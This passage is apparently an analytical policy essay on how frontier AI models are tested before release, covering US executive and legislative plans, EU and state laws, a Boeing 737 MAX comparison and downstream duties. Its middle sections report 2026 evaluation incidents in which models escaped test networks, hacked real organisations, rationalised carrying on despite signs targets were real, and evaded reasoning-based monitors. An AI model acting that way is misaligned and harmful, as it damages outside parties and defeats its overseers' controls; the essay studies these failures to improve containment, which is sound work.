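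On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to create, within 60 days, a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies and can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, who get the model before the public does.

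The order covers much less than the table above. Its threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would fall outside it, though CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements. Under Section 3, the order also cannot be read as authorising any compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risk. The order relies on existing funding. The Federation of American Scientists criticises the NSA's role in both setting and applying the standard, because nobody with the relevant expertise is in a position to catch its mistakes.

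The White House reviewed the resulting framework with companies on 4 August and kept it private. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules". Smaller developers also disliked the secrecy, according to the headline of Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition asked the president on 9 September to publish the framework. A day later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that he had not. Classifying test questions is easy to justify, but it is much harder to see why the procedure, such as who applies, when, and what a bad score leads to, needs the same protection.

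Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (for which the White House now lists SpaceX) signed a further pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised internal controls, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress. Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing the pledge and that Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign, and Meta and Nvidia signed but are not among CAISI's five.

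On 3 December the signatories agreed to deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives 31 December for forming an internal safety team and hiring an external auditor, and 31 January 2027 for setting minimum internal standards. The companies will also "aim" to hold the board review by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because the standards are due a month after the hiring deadline, an auditor may start work before there is much to audit against.

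### Whether the government has held back releases

ARI claims in its blueprint that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The public record contains two cases, both in June 2026, and only one was an order.

The Commerce Department's order, a letter of 12 June, led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By Anthropic's account, quoted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), it barred even the company's own foreign employees from accessing the models. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and the Congressional Research Service also says the government required the suspension. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that the letter required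 a licence for exports and domestic transfers, with penalties for non-compliance. Both models were already on sale, so the government had not held back a release. On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners in a second letter, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

In the other case, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 after the Trump administration asked for a limited rollout. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". The general release followed on 9 July, about two weeks after the request became public. Google also gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, announced on 21 July, and Forlini mentions no delay to that model.

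"Regularly" is therefore too strong, at least based on public information. A company that accepts a delay may never announce it, so the true number could be higher. ARI's claim about the criteria is better supported, because nobody outside the process has seen them.

The Anthropic letter came ten days after an order that disclaimed compulsory licensing. The two do not conflict legally, because the disclaimer limits only what section 3 of the order can authorise, and Commerce used export-control law, which Rozenshtein considers a plausible authority. But a developer deciding whether to volunteer a model now knows that another part of the government can pull it from sale. That may push developers to cooperate early, as OpenAI did, or make them wary of handing over bad results. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, attacked such restrictions as a departure from the pro-innovation strategy,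 according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wants any restriction on a model to come with compulsory disclosure and a right to go to court.

### Legal duties in Europe and the states

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. A company that signs its safety chapter must evaluate each systemic risk before release, judge whether the risk is acceptable using criteria it wrote down beforehand, and send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office.

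The company must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. Because few evaluators are available, the second exception could become a large loophole. The AI Office receives the report but doesn't approve the release. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the duties in the Act bind non-signatories as well. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties, including by issuing fines and ordering companies to restrict or withdraw a model.

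California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when they release a new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. A developer can lawfully report that it used no outside evaluators. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow its own framework.

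New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Changes agreed with the governor removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it imposes no testing duty yet. ARI counts three states with safety-framework laws and objects that these laws require developers to publish a framework but don't guarantee that it is adequate. The laws' incident-reporting deadlines are somewhat firmer.

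### Competing federal plans

ARI proposes a national law for developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. The proposal separates compliance, meaning whether a developer follows its published framework, from adequacy, meaning whether the framework is good enough. The state laws combine these two judgements. Private verifiers could eventually check compliance, but only the government would ever judge adequacy.

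Examinations would move to private verifiers in phases, one risk at a time, and only where the regulator certified that enough competent verifiers existed. At first the government would do every examination. Next, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer would both examine each developer. In the last phase, two verifiers would examine it, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. That pairing is clever because a regulator could compare the two over time and see whether the verifiers that developers chose were more lenient. The government would permanently do a share of the examinations to keep its skills. ARI expects the government to need help because of the volume of work, not a lack of competence, which looks optimistic for an agency with $10 million a year.

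In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's development or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to file by 15 June to keep the June suspension in force. In fact, the administration never had to defend the suspension before a judge in the weeks before Anthropic's models returned.

Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would require developers to submit covered models to the NSA before release and after substantial modifications. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the NSA missed its deadline. The deadline protects companies from indefinite delay,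 but, as with the framework under discussion in June, an understaffed reviewer would approve models by default.

ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also published blueprints. The developers' earlier positions differ from ARI's. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that companies work voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state AI laws. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal would have required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and test summaries, with penalties for false statements, but left testing and release decisions to them. ARI would override state laws only where they are no stricter than the federal one, and would take the judgement of adequacy away from developers altogether. OpenAI has since asked policymakers to increase funding for the federal testing centre, so it and ARI at least agree on the need for a capable public tester.

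| Arrangement | Who tests before release | Who judges the result | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Government, if the developer volunteers | NSA decides coverage | Nobody, under the order itself |
| September pledge | Developer, with a hired auditor | Company and its board committee | The company |
| EU code and AI Act | Developer and, usually, outside evaluators | Developer | Developer; Commission can restrict or withdraw |
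| Ball's proposal | Licensed private bodies | The same bodies | No outsider; uncertified developers lack legal protection |
| ARI's blueprint | Government, later with accredited verifiers | Government | Government for 72 hours, then a court |
| Gottheimer–Lawler bill | NSA | NSA | NSA, if it meets its deadline |

### Boeing's 737 MAX: a regulator that delegated

Several of these plans would let a regulator hand checks to private parties, including ones the developer selects. US aviation has done this for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every airliner design, but it has never had enough engineers to examine each part, so it authorises people in industry to make findings on its behalf. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2004 that these people did more than 90% of certification work. Under a later scheme called Organization Designation Authorization,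 Boeing ran and paid a unit of its own employees who acted for the FAA.

For most of that time, the safety record under the arrangement was very good. Then two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some steep manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down by moving the horizontal tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only when both the angle between wing and airflow and the g-force were high, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, removed the g-force condition, and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. After that, one faulty angle sensor could set it off repeatedly, as happened on both flights.

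The change got past the FAA because of how the two sides had divided the work. They had agreed who would check what based on the earlier, milder design. The FAA kept most of the certification plans at first, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 to Boeing's unit. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the stronger version, but key certification engineers and the people who decided on pilot training did not. Boeing did not send the FAA an updated safety assessment, and it had the FAA's agreement to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about the system. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

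An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had received its information about MCAS in fragments, spread among groups that didn't talk to each other. The FAA could not independently judge whether Boeing's plans for certifying the system were adequate. A House committee's report in September 2020 dealt more with pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of those who responded reported undue pressure. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a reaction within about four seconds. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA about the test.

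The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists on some safety questions, so direct government checks were no guarantee of safety either. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that an unrepaired fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the planes keep flying.

Congress kept delegation but put conditions on it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Under the Act, the FAA approves the individual employees who act for it and assigns them advisers, and managers who interfere with these employees face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the aircraft without the pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates a finding on a critical design feature, it must itself review the assumptions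 about how pilots will react.

The fix has been slow. In February 2024, a month after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, an expert group created by the Act reported that Boeing's designees could still face retaliation. The FAA had taken back the final safety sign-off on each new MAX in 2019. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's delegation for three years, and that September it let Boeing resume signing off some aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks. This resembles ARI's paired verifiers, since the FAA can compare the faults it finds in its weeks with those Boeing finds in the others.

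### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson is that an agreement on who tests what should list the changes that reopen it, such as further training or new permissions. The FAA decided what to delegate when MCAS was a minor feature and did not revisit the decision when MCAS became a powerful one. Developers keep training a model after outsiders have tested it, and they add tools that let it act on its own, which is roughly what removing the g-force condition did for MCAS. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill partly addresses this with its rule on substantial modifications, though much would depend on how regulators defined "substantial".

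Designees also need a route to the regulator that their managers can't block, and so do developers' internal safety teams, including those that six companies have promised to form by the end of December. A regulator can more safely delegate routine tests than the assumptions behind them. The FAA could have let Boeing time the pilots' reactions if it had asked for the timings. For AI, the equivalent assumption might be that a filter will work, or that a model behaves in tests as it does in use.

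The comparison with aviation is only partly valid. The FAA has full authority from the start, because no airliner can carry passengers without its approval, and it can take back a delegated task, as it did in 2019. The US government has no general power to require a test before an AI release, so a developer that tests its own model is not doing a delegated task, and the government cannot take the testing back if the developer does it badly. Congress would have to create that authority before the Boeing reforms could apply to AI.

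Aviation also has agreed measures of safety. A failure that would destroy an aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean less than one chance in a billion per flight hour, and Boeing's designees could at least have compared MCAS with that figure. Nobody has an accepted equivalent for the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon or escapes its operator's limits. A private verifier checking an AI developer would therefore have to use far more judgement than an aviation designee does, and the pressure on Boeing's employees influenced the decisions that required judgement. Until better measures exist, that is a reason to give private verifiers the checks with clear answers, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised on the version it released.

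## Handing a test to an outside evaluator

When a developer commissions a test, it pays the evaluator and usually provides a model, often with some of the model's safeguards removed. If the test concerns hacking, the model is also told to break into a system, and the evaluator's setup has to keep it away from other people's computers. Such a setup failed in 2026 in tests that Anthropic ran with Irregular, a company that builds simulated networks and tests AI models' hacking skills on them for several large developers. The models had internet access, although Anthropic had told them they did not.

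### The procedure, in order

Most of the steps below come from the rules for evaluators in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which the company wrote after those tests. The rest come from what evaluators learned the same year.

The parties start with the question they want answered, because it determines which model the evaluator needs. They should name the exact version and define "reduced safeguards". For Irregular's tests, Anthropic left off the filters and monitoring that surround its public models but kept the models' safety training. Anthropic sometimes tests versions without that training, so an evaluator should know which kind it is getting. The agreement should also include the timetable. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a typical job involves thousands of simulations, with results due in 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time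 to check the network first.

Next they agree on the test environment. Anthropic's default is now a sealed network whose only outside connection goes to the model itself. The prompt should list the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits, and phrase the limits as instructions ("you should not access the internet"), not as claims ("you do not have internet access"). If a claim turns out to be false, a model that has read it may treat real systems as part of the test. The evaluator should also confirm that the task can be solved, because agents that cannot reach the intended target often look for another one. Irregular adds that evaluators need to recheck fictional company names before each use, because someone may have since registered a matching web address.

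The two sides should then name who will verify the isolation, who will watch the runs and who can stop them. Whoever verifies the isolation should inspect the settings and then have the model try to get out, under close supervision and with no internet connection. During the test, an automated monitor that has been given the limits should end any run that breaks them and alert a person. Under Anthropic's rules, the evaluator does both the probing and the monitoring. When the evaluator also built the network, the developer should probably test the connection too, because a builder is likely to repeat its own mistakes when checking its work. Either side should be able to stop a run without asking the other, since a mistaken stop wastes about a day of computing.

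Both parties keep logs of the network traffic and of what the model wrote and did. Anthropic discovered one incident seven months after it happened, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would have missed it. Irregular recommends agreeing in advance on how to share transcripts after an incident.

The two sides also need to agree on the terms for reporting results before the test, because those terms determine what outsiders can learn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing. The three work at METR, which later got better terms. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose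 any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but readers at least know that they cannot check the conclusions.

Finally, the evaluator shuts down the machines, cancels the access keys and looks for anything the model left outside the environment. Attackers may steal a key that is left active. METR (2026) reported that attackers had stolen one of its keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. That key worked only for public models. Losing a key to an unreleased model with its safeguards off would have been far more serious.

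### What happened in Irregular's tests

Anthropic looked for the problem only after OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face. On 23 July Anthropic began searching its own records and stopped all its cybersecurity tests, and by the next day it had found three incidents. The search covered 141,006 runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July.

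The three incidents came from six runs and affected three organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the same company in four of the runs, and Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model were each involved in one. The earliest dated from April. In every case the model was given a "capture-the-flag" task, an exercise in finding a piece of information hidden on a simulated network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access but set no limits on where the model could look. The models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In the Opus 4.7 runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real website.

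Neither company had noticed, and neither had the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact before publishing. Anthropic told Irregular on Monday 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. That delay may have mattered, because Irregular had other clients. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that models from OpenAI and Meta had also reached outside systems during Irregular's tests. Anthropic could stop its own runs, but only Irregular could withdraw the environment from all its clients. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the affair as a fault in the supply chain for evaluations, which seems right, because a mistake by one specialist affects every developer it tests for.

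In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of runs that its automated search had missed. The incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* dates the disclosure to 9 September. The model had accidentally broken its own target, which made the task impossible. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model tried to quit eight times, could not, and looked for another way to finish. The ability to quit might have prevented the incident even with the connection open.

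Anthropic next scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing of similar or worse severity. Using Claude to judge Claude has an obvious weakness, though the scan rediscovered all the cases Anthropic already knew about.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The total probably includes many runs on properly sealed networks, so the figure doesn't measure how often a model goes astray once it has a connection.

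### Was it the setup or the models?

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. It said the models had arguably been reasonable to treat what they found as part of the exercise, since they had been told that nothing was real.

A misunderstanding and a misconfiguration need different remedies. If Irregular had deliberately left the connection on while Anthropic assumed it was off, discussing the setup would have exposed the difference. If a setting was simply wrong, both companies could have mistakenly confirmed that the network was sealed, and only trying the connection would have helped. Irregular says the access was unintentional, which suggests a wrong setting, but it also promises a clearer process for agreeing on each test's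 setup to prevent misunderstandings, so there may have been some of both.

By September Anthropic had revised its view of the models and found two faults in their behaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing a narrow task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from what they had written.

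The run by Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. Its researchers showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had received during the run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its steps. The researchers also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to write that they might be, but it carried on about as often as before. When the researchers inserted an unambiguous statement that the target was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

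In another of these experiments, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% if three of the model's own turns came in between. The runs in the four incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a limit stated once at the start may have little effect by the end. Evaluators should repeat the limit and not rely on it alone.

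Anthropic was investigating its own models and relied heavily on language models to grade the replays, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the differences between conditions. Still, the findings weaken the July account considerably. The other two models also behaved worse than Anthropic's first description implied. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. Anthropic had presented it as encouraging that the research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but in most replays the model kept going.

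The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still believes that sealed networks would have prevented all four incidents, and it is very probably right, since the models used a connection that was already open. But OpenAI's models got out of a network that was meant to be sealed, so evaluators also need models that stop when the seal fails.

Newer models do better on this point. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test by Anthropic with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Most of the scenarios could be solved only by leaving the sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside it in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, Mythos 5.2's output also more often included suspicions that it was being tested, which Anthropic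 says makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

### Who took responsibility, and what changed

Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This was a generous way to begin repairs, but "as if" left open who was actually accountable. Anthropic had delegated the testing, so it remained accountable whatever Irregular did. It also wrote that either company could have checked the connections beforehand, watched the logs live or read the transcripts more thoroughly. On 31 August it conceded more bluntly that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that its security work that spring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

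By then it had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to the new rules, and then let outside tests resume. In later checks, the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Separate monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 run because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. That is a good reason to also monitor network traffic, which does not depend on how the model explains itself.

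Irregular said much less. On 30 July a spokesperson told Axios that its investigation was continuing and that it appreciated Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency". In August it gave a fuller account, writing that a human oversight had let a fictional company name match a real web address, and that incidents had occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. It had disabled the affected evaluation and planned more manual review, a team to challenge its assumptions and a white paper on best practice.

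Irregular traced the problem to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic had written that each of its first three incidents involved a different one. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objected that Irregular gave no dates, no named owners for the repairs and no criteria for outsiders to check them. Irregular also declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients. The criticism is fair, although Irregular may owe its clients confidentiality, and it said it had waited for those clients to comment first.

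Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to conduct an independent investigation, with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that the report METR published on 5 November is separate from that investigation, whose findings still appear to be outstanding. METR also ran an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

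### The UK institute left the connection open on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and the test would resemble a real attack. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in the 10 runs described earlier. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

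That result makes it harder to blame the Irregular incidents on a false statement about internet access, because the same model acted against outsiders when it was deliberately given a connection. The comparison is imperfect, because in several of AISI's runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the limits, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Out-Law, a legal news service, notes that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

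The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They noticed it through general security monitoring, and nobody had built a monitor for the evaluation itself. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

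Anthropic stopped its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July and knew by 24 July that Mythos 5 had reached outside systems. AISI's agents began acting against outsiders a day later. Neither Anthropic's July post nor AISI's report mentions any warning between the two organisations in that time. A developer that halts its own tests because of a model's behaviour should tell every other organisation testing that model the same day, even if it doesn't yet understand the cause.

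AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test. It is also adding live monitoring and checks to confirm that tasks can be solved as intended.

### The five handoff questions applied

The five questions about handing over a job have quite different answers in the two cases when the job is containing the model.

| Question | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a named receiver? | Neither company has named anyone who had to verify isolation | AISI ran the tests itself, but nobody had to watch them live |
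| Has the receiver accepted? | No; neither company knew the network was open | Yes; AISI chose the open connection |
| Has the evidence passed on? | Transcripts existed, but nobody examined them closely enough | Yes; staff were reading the logs within minutes of the alert |
| Has the stop authority passed on? | Yes; Anthropic halted its tests, and Irregular disabled the evaluation | Yes; all runs ended within an hour |
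| Is there a fallback? | None that worked; another company's disclosure prompted the search | General security monitoring, after about three days |

Both cases do best on stop authority, but the power to stop a test was useless while nobody knew anything was wrong. Asking who had to verify the isolation would probably have exposed the gap between Anthropic and Irregular, if the person named had then tested the connection.

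AISI does well on most of the questions and still had an incident. Its main error was to keep a decision it had made for weaker models, much as the FAA kept a division of work it had agreed to for a weaker version of MCAS. The questions can reveal this kind of error only if someone asks them again for each new model.

### Would the industry's guidance have caught the gap?

The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on third-party assessments, based on its members' practices, distinguishes three purposes. In confirmation, the outsider checks the developer's own work by repeating important tests, reviewing their design or tracing whether the evidence supports the safety conclusion. In robustness, the outsider applies its own methods, which can include attacking the safeguards. In supplementation, the outsider provides skills or staff that the developer lacks. A developer can combine the three.

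The Forum asks for rigorous methods, expertise in the relevant risk, appropriate access and "security readiness". To meet the last requirement, an evaluator must show, before it gets privileged access, that it can handle data properly, maintain confidentiality and control who sees sensitive information. These safeguards protect the developer's secrets but do little for an organisation that a model might break into from the evaluator's network.

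An evaluator could therefore have followed the guidance and still left the connection open. The Forum does not make anyone responsible for checking that the test is isolated, watching the runs or stopping them, and it lists secure testing environments for dangerous capabilities among the areas that still need work. It recommends well-defined scopes and clear communication when an outsider supplements the developer's staff, which might have led the two sides to discuss the connection. But it acknowledges that reviewing a test's design cannot catch errors that appear only when the test runs. Repeating a test can reveal faults in the setup, but by then a model may already have been online.

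The Forum presents the document as a description of current practice, not a standard, so it would be unfair to call the omission a broken promise. The fix would be easy. The Forum already wants evaluators to prove that they can handle privileged access before they receive it. It could also require proof of containment, and have someone at the developer try the connection before each test. That would probably have caught Irregular's open network. AISI would instead have needed to reconsider internet access for each more capable model.

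## Passing test results to the companies that use a model

When a developer releases a model, its test results need to reach deployers that took no part in the testing. A deployer told that the model "passed its safety evaluation" can easily conclude that its own product is safe, although the developer never tested that product.

### What a developer's test covers

A developer's evaluation provides evidence about one version of a model, tested under particular conditions for the risks the developer chose to examine. Those risks are mostly general, such as whether the model helps with weapons or hacking. A hospital needs to know whether the model will give a patient with chest pain priority over one with a sprained wrist, which the developer has probably never tested.

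The test conditions also differ from real use. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, describe how the Singapore government's technology agency tests its own chatbots. They point out that most safety benchmarks examine the bare model, and that one of them uses multiple-choice questions, which real users rarely ask. A finished product adds a system prompt (standing instructions included in every conversation), often a search component that gives the model documents, and sometimes extra filters. Goh and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which adding document search or slightly changing the system prompt made models less safe.

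The agency ran 1,600 plain prompts, and 33,600 harder ones built from them, on two chatbots meant for the public. The chatbots responded quite differently, which the agency attributes to their configuration and context. It judged only the chatbots' answers, without examining the models behind them, so a deployer that cannot inspect a model can use the same method.

The developer's results are still useful, because a deployer can't easily find weaknesses that its product inherits from the model. Goh and colleagues warn that testing by deployers could shift the burden away from developers, and say it should add to developers' own tests, not replace them.

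### What has to travel with the model

A deployer needs six things from the developer.

1. The exact version tested. One product name can cover several versions, so the deployer should be able to stay on a fixed one.
2. The tested conditions, including the languages, the length of the inputs, the tools the model could use and whether filters were on. A result obtained with filters does not apply to a deployer that uses the model without them.
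3. Known failures, with rates where the developer has them. The list should include faults that the developer decided to tolerate, because a fault that is trivial in a writing aid may be serious in a clinic.
4. Required safeguards, meaning the filters, limits and human checks that the developer assumed when it judged the model safe.
5. A contact for faults, who can get a problem to the people able to fix it.
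6. Notice of changes, early enough for the deployer to retest, with the old version available in the meantime.

The deployer should also confirm that it can keep the required safeguards running, such as human review of every answer. A reseller adds another handoff, since a warning from OpenAI may have to pass through Microsoft before it reaches Duke.

### Duties along the European supply chain

The EU's AI Act divides these duties among the model provider, the system provider that builds a product on the model, and the deployer that uses the product. Most duties on system providers and deployers apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, credit and emergency triage. These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the standards that companies needed were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27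 July, therefore postponed the rules. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) notes that the duties on model providers kept their original dates.

| Role | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Document the model and inform system providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Assess and document the system; agree in writing what its suppliers must provide | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
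| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, keep logs | Same dates as for the system provider |

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a model provider to record its evaluation results in a file that the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request. Separate documentation for system providers must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII*, this documentation must include at least the intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, the release date and the versions of relevant software. Article 53 mentions evaluation results only for the authorities' file, so a model provider could probably comply by describing a weakness to system providers in general terms, without saying how often it occurs.

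Companies that sign the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commit to keeping this documentation up to date and giving system providers the relevant parts. Developers of open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

A deployer can unintentionally become a provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens when the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital does the last of these if it adapts a general-purpose chatbot to triage emergency patients. The chatbot's original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must give the hospital technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted access for testing. The Omnibus specified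 these three forms of help and made companies that withhold them liable to fines.

The original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Developers therefore have a reason to forbid medical use in their terms, which protects patients only if hospitals comply. A separate paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including suppliers of general-purpose models, to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. This strengthens the hospital's position if the developer is willing to do business with it.

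A different test applies when a company fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on its own data. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not settle who is responsible in that case. Under the working rule, the company becomes a model provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Very few hospitals would use that much, so a hospital can change a model's behaviour considerably without taking on the model provider's duties.

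Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply remain exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A hospital therefore has a legal reason to launch a system before December 2027 and then avoid significant changes to it, even ones that would make it safer. The strength of this incentive depends on which changes count as significant. In June, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported that the AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. One question for them is how to treat a hospital whose system changes because the developer has updated the underlying model.

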